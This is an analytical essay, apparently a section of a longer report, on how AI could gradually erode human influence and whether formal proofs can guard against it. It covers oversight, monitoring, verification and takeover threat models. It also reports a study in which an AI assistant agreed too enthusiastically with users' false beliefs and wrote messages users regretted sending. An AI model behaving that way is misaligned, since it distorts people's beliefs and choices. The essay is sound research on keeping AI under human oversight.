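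### Agency and control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concentrates on institutions and defines meaningful agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This doesn't require them to supervise every action or understand every component. The paper represents agency as a number between 0 and 1, but says the scale is uncalibrated and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. By this standard, it isn't clear whether humanity has lost its agency under the sole ruler, since the ruler is human.

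The paper separates how much agency people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A country under a temporary emergency government might score low on current agency but have good prospects of recovery, while a comfortable democracy about to dismiss its last experienced officials might score high but have poor prospects. Gradual disempowerment would lower the probability of avoiding permanent loss long before most people noticed a change in their current agency.

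This definition gives sensible answers for the rich citizens and the unusable right, since the paper says explicitly that people can lose influence while staying prosperous and keeping their formal authority. But it works well partly because it leaves the difficult judgements to whoever applies it. Two assessors could score the same country 0.3 and 0.7, with no way to tell who was right.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody gets credit for the sunrise. Control has four requirements:

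- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system they rely on have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

An auditor could use the framework as a checklist to find where control fails. With the unusable right, residents can still set the goal of correcting a bad decision, and they can see from the letter that it is bad, but they cannot intervene. The framework also covers losses in which no AI system gains anything. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, everyone may lose a reliable way to settle disputes.

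However, Chin and colleagues let the context and the people who set the goals determine what counts as plausible and reliable. Residents who stop hoping to change the rent law and aim only for a quiet life may reliably achieve that, and appear fully in control. Chin and colleagues do list giving up after a failed goal as one way to lose control, but an assessor who arrived a generation later might never learn what people had given up on.

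### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest attempt to measure disempowerment in practice is *Who's in Charge?*, led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. Two of his three co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

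Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. It distinguishes three kinds: reality distortion potential, where the AI might give a user false beliefs; value judgement distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI; and action distortion potential, where the user hands it decisions that depend on her values.

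The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped to find common patterns without reading users' conversations. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level. The initial screening kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

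Severe cases were rare:

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe value judgement or action distortion potential | between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |

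About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was about 5 percent each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all conversations.

When the AI distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too enthusiastically with what a user already believed, and rarely by inventing things. Users often asked for this. In the most common form of action distortion, the AI wrote a complete message for the user to send, often to a partner or relative. Some users sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

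The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. People discussed risky topics more often over time, but the rates also rose within those topics. The study does not identify the cause. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

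Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs of acting against their values or accepting a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. This may be because people can regret sending the wrong message, but not a false belief they still hold.

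This matters because developers use human preferences to train AI systems. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Ordinary preference training may therefore do little to reduce the problem, though it doesn't seem to make it much worse.

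The study covers one company's product, and the company's own models rated the conversations. It analyzed each conversation separately, without following users over time or collecting data on what they did afterwards, so it probably missed many actual cases. The results are good evidence that the problem exists and that personal topics are riskier than technical ones, but the exact percentages are less certain.

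### Why these rates don't add up to a figure for society

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the study's rate would imply about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. But these could involve 76,000 people once each or 7,600 people ten times each. The rate also gives a teenager's question about a breakup the same weight as a minister's question about a war. The study does not compare its rate with life before AI, when friends and newspapers also encouraged false beliefs.

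Small effects in the same direction could matter more than rare severe ones. Suppose a million voters ask the same AI system about an election, and its answers make each voter one percentage point more likely to switch from candidate A to candidate B. About 10,000 votes would move, changing the margin by 20,000, but a classifier might not rate any of the conversations as even moderate in severity. A few hundred severe cases, such as people with unrelated delusions, would probably not affect the result.

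People could also lose all influence while the measured rate stayed low. *Who's in Charge?* deliberately counts a prisoner as situationally empowered if she understands her situation perfectly and acts on her own values. If AI systems did all the work of government and business without consulting anyone, there would be no conversations about that work to classify. The paper itself describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it measured.

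### The four countries compared

The table shows what each definition would report, assuming that assessors had the data they needed.

| Definition | Sole ruler | Rich citizens | Faithful representatives | Unusable right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of GDP and decisions | May miss the loss | Loss, if wealth no longer comes from work | False alarm | Mostly misses the loss |
| Empowerment | Depends on the method of adding | May show a gain | No loss | Loss, unless paperwork counts as an outcome |
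| Heitzig and Potham's total | Loss | May show a gain | No loss | Loss, if the model reflects practice |
| Oberman's guarantee | Loss for each subject | Depends on the weight of policy | Loss | Loss |
| Effective agency | Left open | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| Setting and achieving goals | Ruler has control, others don't | Loss at the level of policy | No loss | Loss |
| Situational disempowerment | Misses the loss | Misses the loss | No loss | Misses the loss, unless people think the right works |

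The definitions based on agency and control handle these cases best, but neither includes a way to calculate a number. Heitzig and Potham provide a formula, which fails mainly on the case of the rich citizens. A specification could fix this by applying the formula only to goals about public policy. Someone would then have to list the policies, and a proof could show that people had kept their influence over everything on the list, but not that the list was complete.

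### When delegation becomes erosion

The faithful representatives are the hardest case because reasonable people can disagree about them. A strict view like Oberman's has a point, since voters who rely on their representatives' good behaviour are in trouble if it ends. But we also rely on surgeons and pilots, and most of us don't feel we have lost influence over our lives. Oberman partly allows for this by counting a benevolent adviser in a person's favour in his overall index of disempowerment, so she can be better off on balance even though she can guarantee less for herself.

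*Who's in Charge?* takes a more relaxed view, in which neither deferring to a parent or an expert nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Its example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Oberman's driver, who can't find her way without the assistant, is in almost the same position, yet in his model her reliance is a loss of power. The judgment depends on whether we ask how well things are going for her or what she could still do if the assistant became unreliable. The more relaxed view seems reasonable for one driver, who can buy a map, but a society that could no longer govern itself without AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

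Four questions help to separate legitimate delegation from erosion, and they draw on different definitions.

Delegations to AI differ in who agreed to them. The voters chose their AI representatives, but claimants at an automated benefits office usually had no choice, because the director delegated the work. Even when people choose freely, their choice binds only themselves. Thirty years later, many voters will have grown up with AI representatives and never have decided anything without them.

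One test of human influence is whether results change when people change their minds. If voters switch from wanting lower taxes to wanting better schools, a representative that keeps voting for lower taxes no longer represents them, even if they agreed with it when they appointed it.

One test of human influence is whether people came to want an outcome on their own. A representative that flatters voters until they stop paying attention could keep their approval indefinitely, so high approval is weak evidence of legitimacy. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* also suggest this.

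*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts most weight on whether people can take decisions back without unacceptable losses. A legal right to dismiss AI representatives isn't enough if no human could do the job, or if human government would put a country at too great a disadvantage against countries that delegate more.

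## Whether a property of a whole society could be checked

Even if a country agreed on a formal statement of what it means for its people to keep their influence, a verifier would need a model of the country to check that statement against, and the model would have to stay accurate for decades. Researchers in formal verification do have one good reason for optimism, because a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts.

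### From a car to a country

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argues that a requirement can be easier to state for a whole system than for one of its parts. In its example of a driverless car, nobody can define correct object recognition, but it is straightforward to require that the car keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Seshia, adopted the idea.

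If a property of a whole society could be checked, one requirement on the country would be enough, and any mix of AI systems would be acceptable as long as the country met it. Nobody would have to define what it means for a chatbot, a benefits system or a trading program to respect human influence.

In practice, even a car can't meet the simple requirement. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. It therefore proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules based on the legal duty of care, under which each car may make reasonable assumptions about the others. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a rule must guarantee that a car obeying it acts responsibly, and the proof of safety assumes that the other vehicles do too. *Generating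 Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) states that this guarantees the car will not *cause* a collision within the next one or two seconds.

On the road, a proof that one party did not cause a collision is useful because investigators can usually say who did. Gradual disempowerment may not be caused by any one party, so every ministry and company could correctly prove that it did not cause the loss of influence.

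More encouragingly, the 2017 RSS paper aims to prove what it calls "AI-Utopia", meaning that if all road users follow the rules, there will be no accidents. Duties that each car can check for itself would then together guarantee a property of the whole road. Something similar might protect a society if someone could find duties for separate institutions that together preserve human influence. If influence is defined as a national count of human decisions, a quota for each ministry is enough. For any richer definition, whoever designed the duties would have to prove that together they preserve human influence, which again requires a model of the whole country.

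Unlike a car, a society has no manufacturer, boundary or operator. Verification, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, starts with a system, an environment and a property, and it has worked best when the interface between the system and its environment is well defined. In a society, people are on both sides of that interface. The voters whose influence a proof should protect also elect the government that writes the rules and work for the companies that may break them. A manufacturer can redesign a car when a test reveals a dangerous flaw, but nobody would have the authority to redesign a country if a verifier found a possible future in which citizens lose their influence. Most citizens wouldn't want anyone to have that authority.

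### Modelling millions of people

A proof about a society needs a description of what people might do. Assuming they might do anything possible keeps the proof sound, but Seshia and colleagues warn that this can fail even for a single car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may be unable to list all the relevant variables, and a model that allows too much will probably produce so many impossible accidents that verification becomes "useless in practice".

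Human influence adds another difficulty, because people can use their influence to give it away. If voters in the model can do whatever they like, one possible future is that they elect a government that permanently hands every decision to AI. The requirement then fails however well the AI systems behave. A law against that choice would take away an option people have today, but constitutions already make such compromises. Germany's, for example, prohibits any amendment that would abolish democracy. A country could reasonably protect its future voters from irreversible delegation too, but a verifier can't determine how far such a restriction should go.

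The alternative is to learn from data how people usually behave. Large numbers of people often behave regularly, even though one person is hard to predict. If a million people each toss a coin, the share of heads will almost always be within 0.2 percentage points of half. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, recommends model-based guarantees for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. It concedes that they are less suitable when the result depends on individual actions that the law of large numbers can't smooth out.

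Much of politics depends on the decisions of a few people. A few leaders may decide whether to regulate an industry, and one judge may decide a constitutional case. Crowds are more regular, but that depends on people acting more or less independently. A bank can predict its daily withdrawals quite well until a rumour brings all its customers in on the same morning. A society's loss of influence could include several events like this, in which many people act at once.

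### Being right for thirty years

Gradual disempowerment could take decades, so a guarantee against it would have to last as long. The lower bound of (1 − ε)^*n* from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how difficult that is. Suppose each of the *n* steps is one month and the chance of a model error, ε, is 1 percent per step, which would be impressive for a model of a society. The bound then falls to about 30 percent after ten years and 9 percent after twenty.

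| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 89% |
| 10 years | 120 | 30% |
| 30 years | 360 | 2.7% |

People might still keep their influence, since many modelling errors are harmless, but a proof that guarantees only a 2.7 percent chance of this is not reassuring. For 90 percent assurance over thirty years, the chance of a modelling error would have to be no more than about 0.03 percent a month, or 1 in 3,400.

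Periodic reapproval helps only if people find the model's mistakes between approvals and can still correct the consequences. In this example, each one-year approval comes with 89 percent assurance, but thirty in a row using the same model still give only 2.7 percent over the thirty years.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design for keeping correction possible. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, so nobody has to prove that the capable controller will be safe forever. If the check fails, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

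In a society, the trusted controller would have to be people who can run public services and make policy without AI. This is an attractive way to make delegation reversible, but it depends on those people keeping their skills. Unlike a backup program on standby, a caseworker who hasn't decided a claim for ten years gets worse at the job. People could recover from fewer situations each year, even if the AI systems never changed, so a verifier would need regular evidence of how well people can still do the work.

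### When people respond to the rule

Models based on past behaviour can also fail because someone acts on them. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns observed under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adjust to the change, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation is unexpectedly high. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, workers and employers come to expect it, and the benefit disappears.

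Dalrymple and colleagues give a small example involving autonomous cars. A long record of safe driving may show that an autonomous car is safe, but human drivers might behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The record would then no longer apply, even though nobody had altered the car.

A required minimum share of human decisions would face the same problem. Suppose data from many countries showed that governments respond better to voters when officials make a large share of decisions themselves. None of those countries employed the officials to meet a quota. Once a quota exists, a ministry that wants to automate can meet it by keeping its officials and giving each of them 400 AI recommendations a day to approve, which leaves 72 seconds for each recommendation in an eight-hour day.

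This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand strong optimisation. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A floor has this advantage, because if the floor is 500 kinds of human decision, a country that has 500 gains nothing by claiming 501. But ministries still have a reason to reach 500 with as little effort as they can.

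A model that allows people every possible response is immune to the Lucas critique because it doesn't predict how they will respond, but a verifier can prove very little with it. The modeller has to choose between assumptions that people's responses may invalidate and assumptions so weak that no useful policy can be verified. A sensible compromise, which Seshia and colleagues recommend for cars, is to state the assumptions a proof needs and monitor them while the system is running. The assumptions should be easy to monitor and, if there is a human operator, easy to understand. The proof then applies while the assumptions hold, and the monitor warns people when it no longer does.

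### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers from 2026 argue that logic limits what anyone can verify. If these limits ruled out a proof about a society, better models and honest monitoring would not make one possible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever perform a forbidden act, such as opening a safe. Watching the program will eventually reveal any violation, but can't prove that it will never commit one. For example, a program might search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe only if it finds one. To certify that program, the gatekeeper would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution, and no method can do this for every puzzle. So no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe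 ones.

A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing some safe programs, as proof-gating already does. A time limit also makes every such rule decidable, although an always-correct check may take about as long as running the program. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. Among 2.2 million random programs, excluding those he couldn't classify, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one.

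Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite themselves, as societies do when they change their laws. He proves that no general method can tell from a system's certified safety today whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He also rejects using a second general AI to supervise the first, because the supervisor would need a verifier too. His results still allow people to verify one fixed system at one moment. They also allow for restricted systems, such as those that accept new code only with a proof, but these give up some generality, speed or exactness.

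In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) shows that, above some level of complexity, a fixed verifier can't prove both that a case is acceptable and that it is that complex. A case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce a description of it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all acceptable behaviour above a certain level of complexity. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a verifier may still be able to prove that a case is acceptable without proving how complex it is. For example, a program can confirm that a payment is below $500 however long and irregular the claimant's file is.

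*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. They usually do this by finding an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the forbidden result. The earlier proof that a shared register keeps at least 500 kinds of decision in human hands uses an invariant, so it covers an unlimited number of years without examining any of them separately.

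According to Kang and Kim, even a valid proof leaves four risks. The checker may have a bug, the logical theory may be inconsistent, the definitions may not capture what people meant by safety, and the model may not match the system in use. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed four flaws in its proof-checking kernel that people had found with the help of AI. Independent checkers can reduce the risk of such flaws, but checking a proof cannot show that its definitions or model are right.

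For a society, these last two problems matter long before incompleteness does. No country is close to having an agreed definition of influence or an accurate model of itself. A country that had both might eventually encounter a true claim that it could not prove.

### How regulators limit a total in banking

Governments regulate some totals without a complete model of society, and their experience is the best available evidence of how a floor on human decisions might work. Banking shows why they need to regulate totals. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound rather than on the banking system as a whole.

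Suppose each of ten banks owns assets worth 100 and must have capital equal to at least 8 percent of those assets. Each has exactly 8 and then loses 2. A bank with 6 left can meet the requirement again by selling assets until it owns 75. That is prudent for one bank, but if all ten sell at once and prices fall by 3 percent, each loses nearly 3 more. Its remaining capital then supports only about 38 of assets, so it has to sell again. The banks have together made the crisis worse even though each followed the rule.

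After 2008, the international rules known as Basel III added a requirement that depends on the whole banking system. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up when lending is growing unusually fast and can use when the boom ends. The guide for setting it starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-term trend. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide gives a buffer of zero. At 10 points or more it gives 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. In between, it rises in a straight line:

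buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / (10 − 2).

If credit is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the guide rate is 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion would need another €1.25 billion of capital. National authorities start from this result and use their own judgment to set the final figure.

A program could easily prove that a buffer of 1.25 percent follows from a credit-to-GDP gap of 6, but it is much harder to know whether the gap is really 6. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because nobody can estimate the latest trend reliably. If the authorities later revised the gap from 6 to 2, the correct buffer would have been zero, even though the proof contained no error.

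The evidence that such buffers work is moderately encouraging. Spain introduced a similar one in 2000. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues found in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017) that it smoothed the supply of credit and helped firms in bad times. But it did not prevent a banking crisis, and Spain needed European help for its banks in 2012.

Lending can also move to institutions outside the rule. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that British banks lent less when they had to meet higher capital requirements. Branches of foreign banks, which did not face the same requirements, lent more and made up for about a third of the reduction. A rule setting a minimum level of human decision-making in public agencies could be weakened in the same way if agencies passed work to private contractors.

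### Emissions caps

An emissions cap is closer to the register of human decisions because it limits a total directly. In the European Union's trading system, which began in 2005, governments issue a limited number of allowances. Companies can trade allowances, but a power station or factory must surrender one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. If the registry never issues more allowances than the cap permits and every company surrenders enough, we can prove without a model of the European economy that reported emissions don't exceed the allowances in circulation.

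The first cap still achieved little. Governments lacked reliable data on past emissions and issued too many allowances, so companies could comply fully without changing much, and by 2007 the price of an allowance had fallen almost to zero. The EU later tightened the system, and in 2023 the price briefly passed €100.

The cap seems to have reduced emissions over time. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that it prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories under the cap were about half their 2005 level, although subsidies for wind and solar power and a deep recession also contributed.

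Records can be wrong even when the software accepts them. In January 2011, the European Commission suspended transfers between accounts after thieves broke into several national registries and stole emissions allowances. A proof that each transfer followed the registry's procedure would not have revealed that thieves had ordered some of them.

Carbon dioxide is also unusually easy to cap. A tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever a company emits it, and an inspector can estimate the amount from the fuel a power station burns. Human decisions aren't interchangeable like this, and no instrument measures whether someone has really made one.

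### Applying this to a floor on human decisions

The division of labour in these cases suggests what a verifier could do for a country that required people to keep making at least 500 kinds of public decision.

| Rule | A verifier could prove | Inspectors could only monitor | People would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank buffer | The buffer follows from the reported gap, and each bank's reported capital meets it | Whether the figures are right and where lending has moved | How much risk to accept |
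| Emissions cap | The registry has not issued too many allowances | Whether companies report all their emissions | How much pollution to allow |
| Floor on human decisions | The registered number never falls below 500 | Whether officials really decide | Which decisions matter most and who may change the floor |

The proof for the floor could be quite strong within its limits. Government software could block any decision that has no entry in the register, and a cryptographic log could make later changes detectable. A verifier could then prove that the register is complete for every decision that passes through the software. But as Kang and Kim point out, a monitor can block only what passes through it. If a minister follows an AI system's advice in a private conversation, the register will record a human decision.

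Inspectors would therefore have to find out how officials work. They could plant errors in some of the AI recommendations and count how many the officials catch. They could also closely examine 300 files drawn at random. If an official had properly considered all 300, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that officials were rubber-stamping fewer than 1 percent of decisions, because at a rate of 1 percent they would find no rubber-stamped files only about 5 percent of the time. This is good evidence about one year, though not proof, provided the officials didn't know which files the inspectors would choose. The inspectors would need to repeat the check.

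Pérez-Acle advises anyone who wants checkable evidence to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing an attestation before it acts, instead of something it must never do. Similarly, a country could require each ministry to have its staff decide 200 randomly chosen cases a year without AI and publish the results, and let the ministry's permission to delegate expire if it doesn't. A finite record would show whether the exercise took place. The results would also indicate whether people could still act as the trusted backup, though a ministry that handles 200 cases well might not cope with 200,000 in an emergency.

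No inspection can determine whether 500 is the right number, or whether control of the courts should count for more than fishing licences. Citizens and their representatives have to decide these questions, and they may get them wrong, as European governments did with their first emissions cap. Those governments could correct their mistake because setting a loose cap had not weakened their power to set a tighter one. But if a country sets its floor on human decisions too low, the people who need to raise it may already have lost the influence to do so.

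## How this threat model changes the value placed on proof-gating

Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment has a reason to act early, while people can still correct their mistakes. Proof-gating competes with work on courts, elections and public services for scarce money and skilled people. Someone who expects humans to lose influence slowly may therefore value proofs less than someone who mainly fears a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI system.

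### What researchers have said

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual AI systems is enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They call for research on protecting human influence, estimating how much of it people have lost, and understanding the combined behaviour of many AI systems across a civilisation. Extending their doubt from alignment to proofs is an inference, but it seems safe because a proof gate establishes less than alignment would.

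People who hold this view need not reject proofs. Nora Ammann co-wrote both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. She now directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

In 2024 the programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now has the smaller aim of making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk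 AI openly available.

The revised thesis has a paragraph on "stewardship" that closely matches the disempowerment paper's concerns. The question is whether institutions can absorb the new technology and still keep the channels through which people hold those institutions to human interests. But Ammann also hopes proofs will let AI work in domains that today require a person to oversee every step. These aims conflict to some extent, because that person's oversight is one of the channels.

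David Dalrymple, who founded the programme and is now its technical advisor, has changed his position further. In July 2026 he told Nathan Labenz, in the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*, that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination, with everyone who had enough computing power to be dangerous required to use AI through a safe method. He no longer thinks governments or companies will agree to that, partly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment. He expects both rogue and aligned AI systems, and wants proofs to help the aligned ones trust each other's work and form a defensive coalition.

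Dalrymple called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable" over about a century, and "not necessarily bad". He doesn't think people need power to flourish, and he expects them to give up many decisions voluntarily because AI will make those decisions better. So Dalrymple, the guaranteed-safety proposal's lead author, does not offer it as a way to keep humans in charge. He changed course because coordination failed and he grew more confident that AI systems are becoming wise, though he admits he can't pass on the evidence for that confidence to anyone else.

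Labenz also asked Dalrymple how narrow proofs could add up to safety for a whole society. Dalrymple gave the example of a factory that a superintelligent system designs and runs, and that provably makes only protective masks. Verifying this doesn't require predicting a pandemic, and enough such factories would make a pandemic less dangerous. This is a good answer for defence against a particular attack, but it doesn't carry over to human influence, because a country could have thousands of these factories even if people no longer decide which factories to build.

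### The case for discounting proofs

The case for giving proofs less weight has four premises. Some draw on published claims, but applying them to proof-gating is an inference.

One premise is that proofs don't address the cause of gradual disempowerment, because they change neither competitive selection nor an institution's need for people. This is correct for ordinary specifications. But by itself it implies only that proofs are irrelevant to this problem, which is no reason to stop using them against other dangers.

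Another premise is that proofs speed delegation by removing a reason to keep human reviewers. An agency that can't trust an AI system's output has to pay someone to check it, which limits how much it can delegate. Tegmark sees it as a benefit that nobody has to read code that comes with a proof. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. A cheap, reliable substitute would make giving up human oversight more profitable and easier to defend.

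Reviewers do more than find mistakes. A caseworker who checks housing decisions learns how the rules work, notices when they lead to people being treated badly, and can refuse to sign. When a proof replaces the error-checking, the office may also lose the caseworker's other contributions without having decided to give them up.

Proofs might also make a system look trustworthy while it is getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy could look healthy by the usual measures while people lose their influence over it. A city with a valid proof for every payment would have an impressive answer to residents who complained that nobody listened to them any more, even though the proofs were irrelevant to the complaint. This risk depends on people misunderstanding what a proof covers, so clear labelling would help.

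The last premise, that proofs use up scarce talent, is the weakest. A mathematician who works on theories of modelling would probably not otherwise work on housing tribunal reform. AI is also taking over some of the technical work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled a planned machine-learning project because he expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. Money is easier to redirect than expertise, so the premise applies more to a funder choosing between the two fields than to the researchers in them.

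If true, the claim about delegation would weaken the case for proof-gating the most, because it would mean that proofs make the problem worse. There is some recent evidence about what happens to human reviewers when AI produces more than they can check.

### Reviewers at one software company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

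Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase, though not all of it came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with AI review bots:

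| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89) and wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many. Their reviews still covered a smaller share of what the company produced. This looks like relative disempowerment on a small scale, although reviewing code is only one way that engineers influence a product.

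The change did not show up in the company's usual indicators. Its merge rate and the share of changes that engineers later reversed both stayed nearly flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The productivity target included the extra pull requests but did not track who was checking them. This gives some support to the worry about false assurance, since a manager who looked only at the target would have seen a success.

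The study supports half of the mechanism behind the claim about proofs and delegation. When volume outgrew the reviewers, the company used an available substitute. But that substitute was AI bots, which guaranteed nothing. The company cut back human review without waiting for proofs, so proofs might have added little to a change that was already happening. They would also have been a more reliable replacement than the bots.

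*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who think humans must stay accountable at every step. It cites StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid any human review of the code.

Software companies may be a poor guide to other fields, however, because they can usually reverse a bad change within hours. Operators of power grids and medical devices keep people in the loop because a mistake could kill someone. A bot's opinion is not good enough to replace those people, but a proof might be. ARIA wants verified AI to work in these fields, among others, so proofs could speed delegation most where unverified AI has made the least progress. Nobody has measured this, and the study offers little evidence about it because it covers a single firm with unlimited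 AI budgets. The firm also did not assign AI use at random, so the figures on review describe a trend without isolating its cause.

### Hundreds of machine-written proofs

In mathematics, machine-checked proofs were available for some AI results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and about 42 percent of the main results have a version that Lean can check. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others.

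No group of referees could quickly read hundreds of research papers, so automatic checking is most useful at volumes like this. If proofs remove the reason to keep human reviewers, we might have expected mathematicians to say that the 42 percent needed no further attention.

Their advisers, an independent group on mathematics and AI based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had taken a different view in recommendations published a week earlier. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports the group's view that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding, collective checking and responsibility. The group asked AI companies for formal proofs where possible and for money to help researchers understand the results. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased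 AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group described publication as the start of a process in which people still need time to absorb the work.

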